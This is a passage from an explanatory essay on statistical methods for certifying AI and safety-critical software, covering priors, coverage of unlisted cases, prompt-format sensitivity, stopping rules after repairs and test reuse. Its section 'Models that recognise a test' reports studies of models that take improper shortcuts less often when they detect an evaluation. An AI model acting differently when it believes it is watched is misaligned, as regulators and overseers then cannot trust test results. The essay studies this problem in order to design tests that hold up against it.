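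Doubts about a software update also increase the test miles needed. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs 19 million miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch. This is because the assessor had strong independent grounds for trusting the old version but trusts the new one only by comparison with it.

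#### Nuclear protection systems and doubts about independence

A nuclear reactor's protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong, can be simple enough that an assessor may reasonably believe it has no faults. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 70% confident that the system has no faults and wants to show that it fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. If the demands are independent, about 21,000 without a failure give 95% confidence, compared with about 30,000 under the clean-run formula.

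The assessor may also suspect that the trials are positively correlated. If φ is the probability the assessor gives to this, then however long the clean run, confidence cannot rise above

θ / [θ + (1 − p)φ].

With φ at 5%, the ceiling is 93%. To reach 95%, the assessor must bring φ below about 3.7%. More clean trials will not lower φ because, under the least favourable belief, a bad system whose first success guarantees all the others would produce the same record as a perfect one.

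No one could reasonably believe that driving software or a language model has no faults. Once that possibility is ruled out, confidence eventually falls as clean trials accumulate, because such a long clean run starts to suggest that the test is faulty. For example, a regulator might be 90% confident that the medication assistant meets the one-in-1,000 goal and see a 1% chance that the trials are correlated. In the worst case, the regulator's confidence in the 1% limit would be 98% after 300 clean trials, 82% after 3,000 and 38% after 5,000.

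A few failures can help the system's case. Salako and Zhao find that isolated failures allow confidence in the system to approach certainty as successes accumulate, because they show that the test can detect failures and that the outcomes are not completely dependent on each other. A zero-failure rule would deny approval after the first failure. The regulator can get some of the same reassurance without waiting for the assistant to fail by planting known harmful answers among those the pharmacists score.

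#### Where the starting belief comes from

Beliefs that are conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the lowest probability that a system will handle its next m demands without failing. Suppose the regulator starts with 50% confidence in the one-in-1,000 goal and the assistant passes 300 trials. By their formula, the chance that it handles the next 300 questions without a failure is at least 61%, and that minimum occurs when the alternative to meeting the goal is a failure rate of 0.39%. Someone who reused the alternative from the earlier claim, a rate of just over 1%, would report 70% and wrongly call it conservative.

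A regulator could reasonably approve a nuclear protection system on this basis if evidence supported the starting belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at what fraction of similar systems, built and checked in a similar way, later proved free of dangerous faults. For cars, they would base the belief on a simple backup system that stops the vehicle safely without using machine learning, because engineers can verify such a system by established methods.

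The medication assistant has no comparable history. If the company supplied the 90%, it would cut the requirement from 299 trials to 83 by expressing confidence in its own product. The regulator could still use the formula in reverse to calculate how much confidence before testing would make the available trials sufficient, and then ask the company to justify that figure.

### Proving part of the input space safe

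In the importance-sampling example, the 99% of questions that did not concern high-risk drugs kept the bound at about 0.6%. If someone could prove that the assistant handles all of those correctly, only the high-risk questions would need a statistical bound. Five failures in 500 high-risk questions give an upper bound of about 2.1% on their failure rate. These questions make up 1% of use, so the bound on the overall failure rate would be about 0.02%.

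Ray and Thakkar do this automatically for computer programs. The user provides the program, a definition of failure and the probability of each input. Their tool, DiSE, divides the inputs into regions according to the branches in the program's code. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for logical proofs, to try to show that every input in a region has the same outcome. If the solver succeeds, the region needs no trials. Otherwise, DiSE runs the program on random inputs from that region.

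The example used for DiSE is a safety monitor whose inputs are usually small numbers. For inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of use, the code always returns the correct answer, and one call to the solver proves it. The fault can occur only in the remaining 0.57%, under a condition too complicated for the solver. Ordinary random testing would reach that region about once in 176 runs. DiSE samples only there, so every run tests an input that might trigger the fault.

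DiSE outputs an estimate of the failure rate with a margin of error, and the true rate lies within that margin at the chosen confidence level. The margin is the sampling error in the regions DiSE has tested plus the total probability of the regions it has neither tested nor proved. If DiSE cannot calculate a region's probability exactly, it must add a third term to account for that. The guarantee holds whenever the user stops, because DiSE uses anytime-valid bounds.

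If the unproved region makes up a share w of use and fails at rate r, the overall failure rate is w × r. Showing with 95% confidence that this is below a limit τ takes about 3w/τ failure-free trials inside the region. For a limit of one in a billion, ordinary testing needs three billion such trials. Proving all but a thousandth of use reduces this to three million, and proving all but a millionth reduces it to 3,000.

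#### Results on small programs

Ray and Thakkar began with 601 programs from a software-verification competition. They excluded 158 that used features their tool cannot handle, 86 with no variable input, 84 that crashed under analysis and 147 that took too long, which left 126. DiSE found the exact failure rate for 59 of them, while a method that relied on proof alone found it for 51. DiSE's typical margin of error was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for proof alone.

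Plain random sampling never gave an exact answer, but its typical margin was smaller still, at 0.05 points, because many of the programs had rates close to zero. The combination helps most when failures are rare and confined to a small region. In one such case, it reached a decision after about 520 runs, while plain sampling had not reached one after 200,000. Plain sampling was more efficient when the event of interest occurred in more than about 1% of runs. The competition programs also had no record of real use, so the researchers assigned all of them the same invented input probabilities.

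#### Why the method does not carry over to large neural networks

A small program's branches divide its inputs into regions, and a solver can often follow each branch to its end. A language model passes every question through the same billions of multiplications, so we can't use its code in the same way to separate safe questions from dangerous ones. Even a proof about one question and its close variants would cover a negligible share of what patients might type.

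DiSE also needs exact probabilities for regions of input. It gets them by assuming that each input number varies independently, which is untrue of the words in a sentence. And it requires a failure condition that a computer can evaluate with certainty. Randomness in the model's answers is a smaller obstacle, because the tester can treat the random seed as one more input.

A company can still use the arithmetic if it changes its product so that fewer questions reach the language model. Suppose patients chose their medicine and question from menus, and the assistant replied with stored answers that pharmacists had checked one by one. Only questions outside the menus would go to the model. If those were one in 1,000, and the stored answers contained no deadly errors, the one-in-a-million limit on deadly answers would require about 3,000 clean trials instead of three million. At ten minutes each,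 scoring would take 500 hours instead of 500,000.

A regulator would have good grounds to approve a system built like this, because independent experts can recheck both the proof and the sample. The weak point is the share of questions that reach the unproved part. If it were 1% instead of 0.1%, the same 3,000 trials would support a limit of only one in 100,000. But the company can measure that share from its own logs, and a share of one in 1,000 is large enough to confirm by counting, unlike a failure rate of one in a million.

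## Failures in cases that were never listed or sampled

A company can measure what share of questions reaches the unproved part of its product, and any test that covers only some of the cases in use needs a similar figure. Suppose the regulator lists the kinds of question patients ask, and those kinds make up a share c of all questions. The overall failure rate is then

c × (failure rate on listed kinds) + (1 − c) × (failure rate on unlisted kinds).

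Suppose a regulator's list covers 98% of the questions a medication assistant receives, and the assistant never fails on those questions. If it fails on 10% of the rest, it gives a harmful answer to one question in 500 (0.02 × 0.1). The regulator would not discover this however many times it ran the list.

How much failures on unlisted questions matter depends on the limit for the overall failure rate. An assistant that fails on one question in 500 meets a 1% limit, and would still meet it if it failed on nearly half of the unlisted questions. Under a limit of one in a million, a 10% failure rate on unlisted questions would be acceptable only if fewer than one question in 100,000 were unlisted.

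The first term is zero only if the assistant handles every question of each listed kind, but the regulator has usually tried just one or two of each.

### Random samples from the wrong population

A random sample of 300 patients' questions would contain about six unlisted ones on average, and would have a 0.2% chance of containing none. The assistant that fails once in 500 questions would pass all 300 about 55% of the time. The regulator would be right to approve it under a 1% limit, because its true failure rate is 0.2%.

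The statistical rule loses this advantage if the sample comes from a population that lacks the difficult questions. Suppose the regulator samples from a log of typed questions, but 2% of questions after approval are spoken. Passing 300 trials puts a bound of 0.99% on the failure rate for typed questions. The assistant might fail on every spoken one, so the bound for all questions is 0.98 × 0.99% + 2%, or about 3%. More trials would reduce only the first term, so the bound would stay above 2%.

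In the extreme case Kaur describes, a model might be harmful only on a kind of prompt that hardly ever appears in the test but makes up nearly all of its use. A test with no failures therefore puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use unless the tester can justify an assumption about how the prompts in use differ from the sampled population. For example, if no kind of question is more than five times as common in use as in the sampled population, the failure rate in use is at most five times as high, and a bound of 0.99% becomes about 5%.

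Kaur found that the prompts in public safety suites resemble one another about three times as closely as they resemble real users' queries, which suggests that a cap like this would be hard to justify for those suites. By a different measure, AdvBench and HarmBench were roughly as far from each other as from the users' queries, so a model that passed both would not have been tested on a representative range of use. Both measures compare only text, so they cannot show how much the failure rates differ.

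### Estimating the share of unlisted cases

If the regulator writes the list first, the pharmacists can easily estimate the unlisted share by drawing new questions at random and counting how many are not of a listed kind. They only need to sort the questions, which is much quicker than scoring answers.

Often, however, the regulator builds the list from a log of past questions, so every question in the log is of a listed kind. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the log itself to estimate how much is missing:

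share of unseen kinds ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of cases seen.

Suppose the pharmacists sort 10,000 logged questions by drug and topic, and 200 kinds occur exactly once. The estimate is that 200/10,000, or about 2%, of future questions will be of a kind not in the log.

To see why this works, suppose one question is removed at random from the log. Its kind will be missing from the other 9,999 only if it occurred once. This is true of 200 of the 10,000 questions, so the removed question will be of a new kind 2% of the time. The next patient's question should be of a new kind about as often.

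The standard error of the estimate is roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₁ is the number of kinds seen once, N₂ is the number seen twice, and n is the number of questions. If 80 kinds occurred twice, the standard error is 0.19 percentage points and the 95% upper bound on the unlisted share is about 2.3%.

The regulator can then test the unlisted questions directly. Another 10,000 questions would contain about 200 of them. If the assistant passed all 200, the upper bound on its failure rate for unlisted questions would be 1.5%. Multiplying the two bounds shows that unlisted questions add at most about 0.035% to the overall failure rate. This figure holds with at least 90% confidence, because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. Scoring the 200 answers would take the pharmacists about 33 hours.

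The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind. If the pharmacists sorted questions only into doses, missed doses and combinations, no kind would occur just once and the estimate would be zero. If they treated every wording as a separate kind, nearly every question would be unique and the estimate would approach 100%. Ideally, two questions would be of the same kind only if the assistant would handle both correctly or neither, but nobody can check this without testing both.

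The estimate also assumes that future questions come from the same population as those in the log, so the launch of a popular new drug could make it wrong within a week. Repeated questions from the same patient can also distort it. If 50 of the 200 patients who asked a unique question had asked it twice, those 50 kinds of question would no longer count as seen once, and the estimate would fall to about 1.5%.

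### Scenario-based tests of driverless cars

Proving a driverless car's safety by driving takes hundreds of millions of miles, so the industry prefers to test chosen dangerous scenarios, often in simulation. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) that testers cannot yet use this practice to measure how much risk remains. Testers divide driving into types of scenario, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead at a range of speeds and distances, and often judge their progress by how many types they have covered. Even full coverage leaves the probability of a crash unknown, because it does not show how often the car will meet each type or how often it will fail there. To calculate the overall failure rate, the tester must multiply each type's share of driving by the failure rate within it and add the results. This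 is the same formula as for listed and unlisted questions, with one term for each type of scenario.

Zhao and colleagues also question whether chosen scenarios are always better at finding faults. Suppose a fault affects one case in 10,000, and all the affected cases belong to one type of scenario. The tester can run 1,000 cases, either drawn at random from ordinary driving or split equally among 50 scenario types.

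| Share of driving taken up by the faulty type | Chance that 1,000 random cases reveal the fault | Chance that 20 cases of each type reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1%, but nobody listed the type | 10% | 0% |

The equal split works better when the faulty type makes up less than a fiftieth of driving, because that type then gets more tests than it would in a random sample. When the faulty type is common, most of the tests in an equal split go to scenarios where the fault cannot occur.

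Simulation adds the problem that a simulated car may fail more or less often than a real one. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios and 58 in 2,000 simulated ones. They treat this as close enough to certify, at 95% confidence, that the real and simulated rates differ by no more than two percentage points. Another 50,000 simulated scenarios then narrow the range for the simulated near-miss rate to between 2.7% and 3.0%. Allowing for the two-point difference, the rate on real roads is between 0.7% and 5.0%. But the 500 real scenarios alone would give a range of about 1.8% to 5.0%, so the 50,000 simulated ones hardly change the upper limit. To get more from simulation, engineers would need to show that it matches reality much more closely, which takes more real driving.

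### Modelling the operational profile

To convert scenario results into a failure rate, evaluators need to know what share of real use each scenario makes up. Wiesbrock proposes a way to estimate these shares for systems that work in complicated surroundings, using automatic trains as the main example. Engineers already describe such surroundings with an ontology, a structured list of the things a system may meet, their attributes and the logical rules that connect them. An ontology for trains might include tracks, signals, weather and people near the line. Wiesbrock adds probabilities to the ontology because it can express that two conditions never occur together, but not that summer days are usually warmer than winter ones.

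Ten attributes with five possible values each have almost 9.8 million combinations, too many for anyone to estimate a probability for each. Wiesbrock asks engineers only for the overall frequency of each value (50 numbers in this case) and for simple functions that describe how attributes depend on each other. An algorithm then works out a complete probability distribution. Testers can use it to draw representative cases and decide how many they need.

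They can also use it to correct old results. In Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs, both testers would have found the true accuracy if they had weighted their results by the actual proportions of the two animals.

The weak point of the usage model is its assumptions about how the attributes depend on each other. Suppose 10% of questions come from patients who take warfarin, and 10% of questions are about painkillers. If the two are unrelated, 1% of questions involve both, but the true share could be anywhere from zero to 10%. An engineer who doesn't realize that warfarin patients ask about painkillers more often than other patients do would include too few questions about this dangerous combination, and the frequency of each attribute would still look right. Comparing the usage model with a log of real use could reveal the mistake.

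A log can also reveal hazards missing from the model. If nobody thought to include fallen trees, the model gives them a probability of zero, and no sample drawn from it will contain one.

### Small changes to listed cases

A case can also be new only in its wording or layout. Levy and Perl report that small changes of this kind switch leading models between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. The figure comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), but the original study measured something different.

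Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 test cases from AIR-Bench, a public suite of dangerous requests, and put each into 20 formats that differed in details such as capitalization and the wording of the opening instruction. They gave these prompts to 11 open-weight models, most of them small, and had another model score the 35,200 responses. The gap between a model's average safety scores in its best and worst formats was at least five percentage points for most models and 20 points for one, Mixtral 8x7B.

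The 5–20% is therefore a range of average scores, not the rate at which individual answers changed. That rate may be higher, because new refusals and new answers cancel out in the average. Random variation between runs may also explain some of the range. But format probably had a real effect, since about a quarter of the researchers' pairwise comparisons were statistically significant, compared with the one in 20 expected by chance.

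Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators should not rely on benchmarks. They compare AI tests with crash tests. Engineers expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at any lower speed, because they understand the physics. Nobody has a similar theory of which changes to a prompt matter. This is a strong argument against assuming that a model that passes a listed prompt will handle other versions of it. The argument is weaker against testing on a random sample of real prompts in their original formats, because the upper confidence bound does not depend on knowing why the model fails.

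Format affects accuracy as well as refusals. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 percentage points. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) cites earlier advice to report results across several plausible formats instead of one.

Medical questions show the same weakness, at least in older models. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) found that models usually handle synonyms and misspellings but are more likely to fail when the sentence structure changes. In one example, restructuring the description of a patient changed the diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs. The paper also cites an experiment in which adding irrelevant sentences reduced performance by 20% for LLaMA2-7B and 38% for Mistral, while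 GPT-4 was more stable.

#### Consistency in the newest models

Recent models are more reliable, but they still fail on variants of questions they can answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three variants of each. They ran 18 models six times on each of the 544 questions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 86%.

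The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its 16 answers were independent, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It got all 16 right 92.4% of the time, because its results were nearly always consistent when it was given the same question again.

Results on different versions of a question were much less closely linked. Among the 12 best models, failing one version only weakly predicted failing another. When one of these models failed in a group of four versions, it usually failed just one. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Models failed that version in 78 of 108 runs, and the other three versions combined in 11 of 324.

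If a regulator's list had contained only those three versions, most of the models would probably have passed, and repeating the list would not have exposed the failures on the fourth. For a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, adding new versions of a question is therefore much more informative than repeating old ones.

The 86% does not measure reliability in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model had failed it during development, so the set is unusually difficult for models. Misread images also caused 73% of the wrong answers. On groups of questions that contained only text, the nine best models got all 16 answers right 83% to 97% of the time.

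### Sampling around each listed case

Levy and Perl recommend automatically testing many small variations of each case. They use two existing tools, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) and gRoMA, which applies RoMA to a whole category of inputs.

RoMA starts with one input, such as a photo in which a neural network correctly detects a pedestrian. It makes many random changes to the photo, none larger than a stated size, and records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer each time. It then tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they do not, it applies a mathematical transformation that may bring them closer to one. Finally, it uses their mean μ and standard deviation σ to calculate the probability that a score exceeds t, the level that counts as a failure:

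1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose 1,000 altered photos give scores with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and any score above 0.5 is a failure. That threshold is five standard deviations above the mean, so RoMA calculates a failure probability of about one in 3.5 million. Counting no failures in 1,000 trials would only give an upper bound of 0.3% on that probability.

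The much lower figure depends on the normal curve remaining accurate far beyond the observed scores. Suppose one altered photo in 10,000 triggers a separate fault, such as an error caused by glare at a particular angle. There is a 90% chance that a sample of 1,000 would contain no such photo, in which case a test of normality could not detect the fault. The true failure probability would be about 350 times the calculated one.

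gRoMA draws a random set of inputs from one category, runs RoMA on those that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. It adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, the general-purpose bound that requires so many trials when failures are rare. Because it leaves out inputs that the network already gets wrong, its result does not include pedestrians missed in unaltered photos.

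#### The assumption of normality

RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values on networks of about 300 neurons. They took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculations took hours.

With language models, random typing errors often produced scores that were not normally distributed, even after the transformation. In a test where researchers could calculate the exact robustness, the estimate was still close, at 94.44% against a true 94.61%. That is accurate enough for a failure rate of around 5%, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1,700 times a one-in-a-million limit.

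Levy and Perl acknowledge that RoMA gives no formal guarantee when the scores are not normally distributed. One of their remedies is to test a different kind of change that does produce normally distributed scores, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. The medication assistant's certificate would then not cover misspelt drug names, even though patients would still enter them.

#### The braking case study

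Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with the camera system of an automatic emergency brake. They set a limit of one failure per billion hours and divide it among glare, a scratched or obscured lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. The total is again the sum of each condition's share multiplied by its failure rate, with no term for conditions that nobody listed, such as fog.

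The case study is a proof of concept and reports no measurements. Its limit also appears unattainable. Even if every photo had an estimated failure probability of zero, reducing the margin to one in a billion at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 billion billion photos under Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 photos, the margin would be 1.5%. The tools measure failures per altered photo, so the regulator would also need a way to convert the result into failures per hour.

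Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality may cause regulators to reject safe systems, and that random changes may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. RoMA and gRoMA seem more useful for comparing how well a system handles glare and scratches than for confirming a very low failure rate.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a test made up of real cases can mislead if the model detects the test and behaves differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are monitored, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

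In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take an improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1. The author calls the work tentative, and these figures come from a single task.

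Developers do not always report such effects. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. But the company said little or nothing about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

If a model fails 7% of the time when it detects a test and 34% of the time otherwise, a larger sample from tests it detects will only measure the 7% more precisely. Drawing the medication questions from real use would make the test harder to detect, but 300 unrelated questions in quick succession might still look unusual. The regulator could instead run a supervised trial in a few pharmacies and score a random sample of the answers before patients see them.

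## Testing again after a failure has been repaired

If the medication assistant gives a harmful answer during its test, the company will normally repair the fault and ask for another test. Under a plan that allows some failures, the regulator could instead keep counting and approve the assistant with the fault still in it. Safety-critical industries rarely accept this. They require developers to remove every known fault, so software passes an operational test only if it completes a required number of trials in a row without a failure. After a failure, the usual rule is to repair the software and repeat the same test from zero.

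Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this rule because of a real case, the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The software's failure rate had to be below one in 1,000 demands, and the reactor's operator offered to show this with 99% confidence, which takes 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. A single failure in 6,636 demands would give the same bound, but the regulator would not license a system with a known fault.

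Starting again from zero discards the failure as well as the demands the software handled before it. This seems cautious because the repaired software gets no credit for those demands, but the failure is also evidence about the software's quality. If the software fails on its third demand, it was probably badly built or too complicated, and one repair is unlikely to have fixed that.

### Stopping rules that count earlier failures

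Littlewood and Wright start by treating every failure rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After r failures in n demands, the probability density of p is proportional to

pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ.

The testers then work out how many further demands without a failure would make it 99% probable that p is below one in 1,000. The answer depends only on the total numbers of demands and failures, so they can tabulate it before the test. The required total is 4,602 demands with no failures, 6,635 with one, 8,402 with two and 10,041 with three.

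Suppose the system first fails on demand 1,200. After the repair it must handle another 5,435 demands without a failure, which is more than the original test required. If it fails again 2,500 demands later, at 3,700 in total, it must then handle another 4,702 without a failure.

Under this rule, however, a late failure makes the next test shorter than the first. Littlewood and Wright therefore prefer a rule based on a prediction, such as requiring a 99% probability that the system will handle its next 46 demands without failure. Their rule also requires 4,602 demands at the start but is much stricter after a failure.

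| First failure occurs on demand | Further clean demands: 99% confidence in the failure rate | Further clean demands: 99% chance of handling the next 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

In this model, the probability of failing on the next demand after r failures in n demands is (r + 1)/(n + 2). The first failure doubles the numerator, so the testers need about twice as many demands to bring the probability back down. Littlewood and Wright argue that an operator cares about how the system will perform, and that a 99% bound does not show how high the failure rate might be in the remaining 1% of cases.

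Both rules assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. This is cautious if the repair works, but not if it introduces a worse fault. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their model cannot represent the second case, though the rule they prefer, the prediction rule, still gives some protection. If the system fails on demand 4,602, the first rule accepts the repaired version after 2,033 clean demands, which on their own show only that its failure rate is below about 2.3 in 1,000. The prediction rule requires 4,627, so the repaired version has to pass the original test without relying on the earlier version's results.

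The order of the demands matters too. The reactor's testers found it convenient to run demands in batches, one type of accident at a time. A failure's position in such a sequence has no statistical meaning, so they would have to finish all 4,602 demands before applying either rule. The same would be true if the pharmacists scored all the questions about doses before any about drug combinations.

### Passing by persistence

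Suppose the medication assistant fails on exactly 1% of questions and the company's repairs achieve nothing. It has a 5% chance of passing a 299-trial test. If a bad system passes each attempt with probability η, its chance of passing at least once in G attempts is

1 − (1 − η)ᴳ,

which is about 40% for ten attempts. The attempts are also cheap, because each one ends at the first failure. On average, the company would need only about 1,900 questions in total to get its clean run of 299.

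Giving each new attempt a smaller share of the total error allowance prevents this. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) give attempt number r a share of 6/(π²r²), the same split described earlier for repeated looks at one test. The chance of ever approving a bad version then stays within the allowance. With a total allowance of 5% and a limit of 1%, the assistant would need 348 clean trials on its first attempt, 486 on its second, 567 on its third and 806 on its tenth.

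The table compares the rules for an assistant that fails 1% of the time and never improves. Every attempt uses new random questions.

| Rule after a failure | Chance of approval within six attempts | With unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the 299-trial test from zero | 26% | Certain |
| Littlewood and Wright's first rule: 299, 473, 628 and so on trials in total | 13% | Certain |
| Their prediction rule: about 300 more trials in total for each failure | 6% | 6% |
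| Shrinking error budget: 348, 486, 567 and so on clean trials on the new version | 4.5% | Under 5% |

Littlewood and Wright's first rule passes bad assistants more than 5% of the time because it extends the test after a disappointing result. This is a problem for a regulator who has promised to keep that rate to 5% or less. It need not concern someone who accepts Littlewood and Wright's starting belief, since a Bayesian conclusion depends on the results and not on the reason for stopping.

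An advantage of the error budget is that it assumes nothing about the repairs. Each version passes or fails on its own trials, so a repair that makes the assistant worse cannot benefit from the earlier record. The first test is only slightly harder for a good assistant to pass. One that fails once in 1,000 questions has a 71% chance of passing it, compared with 74% under the ordinary rule. Later attempts become much harder.

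The regulator could also set a maximum number of attempts and divide the allowance equally among them. Each attempt would require 408 clean trials if three were allowed, and 528 if ten were allowed.

All of these remedies depend on an honest count of attempts. If the company can commission tests privately and submit only the one it passed, the regulator will treat the tenth attempt as the first. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) gives an unusually open account of repeated attempts. Its developers built software that replaces personal details in documents before a language model sees them. They tested it, analysed the errors, wrote a new version and tested that on new documents. They announced beforehand that the seventh set of documents would be the last and that they would publish the result whatever it was. The software missed some of its thresholds.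 They made no statistical correction for the repeated cycles and changed several scoring rules after seeing data, but readers can see how many attempts there were.

#### An experiment with an AI developer

Sun and colleagues tested their error budget on AI systems that analyse data. One system decided whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. It failed if it declared two products equivalent when they were not, and the limit on that failure rate was 5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer, proposing ten updates in each of 20 runs. The testers froze each version, then tested it on newly simulated studies.

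With no checks, every run put into use at least one version whose failure rate was above the limit, and the worst had a failure rate of 9.8%. When the testers reused one stored set of simulated studies, they approved a version above the limit in 20% of runs. When they used new studies each time and the error budget, they approved no such version in any run. The final versions still detected truly equivalent products 82% as often as those chosen by a procedure that knew the failure rates almost exactly.

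In a second experiment, on a system that decides whether to launch new features in a shopping app, the stored set caught every harmful update because they all happened to fail in scenarios the set included. In the drug experiment, the harmful updates failed in scenarios outside the set.

A regulator of medical advice would find this procedure more expensive to copy, because a pharmacist would have to score the medication assistant's answers. Sun and colleagues could have a computer score as many simulated studies as they needed, because they had created each study and knew the right decision for it.

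### Reusing the same questions

New questions cost money, so a regulator may prefer to reuse the old ones. An assistant with a 1% failure rate would fail about three of 299 questions. If the company fixes those three failures and breaks nothing else, the assistant will probably pass the retest, because it has already answered the other 296 questions correctly. The retest confirms that the repairs work on those three questions but gives almost no new information about others, especially if the company kept the repairs small, as developers often have reason to do.

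Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a new version copies a sound system's decisions on every stored test case and makes the wrong decision everywhere else. It would pass the stored test even though its true failure rate is 100%.

Machine-learning researchers have long faced a milder form of this problem. They keep back a holdout set, data not used in training, to check whether a model works on new cases. Each time they look at the result and adjust the model, the holdout set becomes a little more like training data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposed a reusable holdout set, which researchers can consult only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The algorithm calculates the same figure on the training data and on the holdout set. If the two results are close, it returns the training figure, so the researcher learns very little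 about the holdout set. Otherwise it returns the holdout figure with random noise added.

Methods that add noise need very large datasets to give a useful guarantee. Feng, Pennello and colleagues, a team that included four researchers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), looked for a method that would work with the smaller datasets common in medicine (*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, 2022). Their procedure tells the developer only whether each modification was approved.

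With such limited feedback, the developer's possible modifications form a tree. There is one possible first modification, two possible second ones (one after approval and one after refusal), four possible third ones, and so on, which makes 1,023 possible tests over ten rounds. Dividing the error allowance equally among all of them keeps the overall error within that allowance, whichever path the developer takes. Feng and colleagues improve on this equal division by passing the allowance from approved modifications on to later tests and by accounting for similarities between versions.

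The medication regulator has an easier problem because the process ends at the first approval. The tenth attempt can only follow nine refusals, so the allowance needs to be divided into only ten shares, one for each attempt. The regulator could therefore use a single secret set of 528 questions for all ten attempts and keep the chance of a false approval to at most 5%. The company must not see the questions, so the regulator could not send them to a model running on the company's own servers, where they would appear in the logs.

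Keeping the test questions secret conflicts with requiring the company to remove every known fault. A company told only that certification was refused does not know what to repair, but if the regulator shows it the harmful answer, it learns one of the questions. For safety-critical systems, a fresh sample after each disclosed failure is therefore usually worth the time, about 50 hours of scoring for 299 questions.

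#### How much harm reuse does in practice

Reusing a test set often causes less overfitting than the theoretical worst case. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a study of AI agents that do machine-learning research, cites earlier evidence of this from repeatedly used benchmarks. One explanation is that developers do not deliberately exploit the test set.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a small language model made up to 200 rounds of changes to a program that classifies types of forest. One common rule is to try several changes and keep whichever scores best on a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Nearly 20% of the changes accepted under this rule brought no real improvement, but the program still became about 7.0 percentage points more accurate. Scores on the reused set overstated that gain by only 0.4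 points.

Their own method returns only the decision and divides the error allowance across all possible histories, much as Feng and colleagues do. It accepted far fewer changes, none of them false, and ended with almost the same accuracy.

These results are reassuring about average accuracy, which depends on thousands of examples. A zero-failure test is easier to undermine because its result can depend on three questions, and correcting the answers to those three changes the certification decision from refusal to approval.

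### Whether an update inherits earlier evidence

Companies also change systems that have passed. A new version of the medication assistant might have a different underlying model, a longer list of drugs or rewritten instructions. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider this too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system and the old record remains relevant.

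The case for the strict rule is stronger for systems built on language models. In their work on AI analysts, Sun and colleagues cite a test in which replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku raised an agent's rate of false discoveries from 8.2% to 78%, against a target of 10%. Developers can make this kind of change by editing one line of a configuration file.

#### Why "no worse than before" can mislead

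Even if a regulator is certain that an update has made the assistant no worse, they can be too optimistic about the new version if they start from their beliefs about the old one and update them with new tests. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved this in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. The method seems cautious because it assumes that the new version is only as good as the old one.

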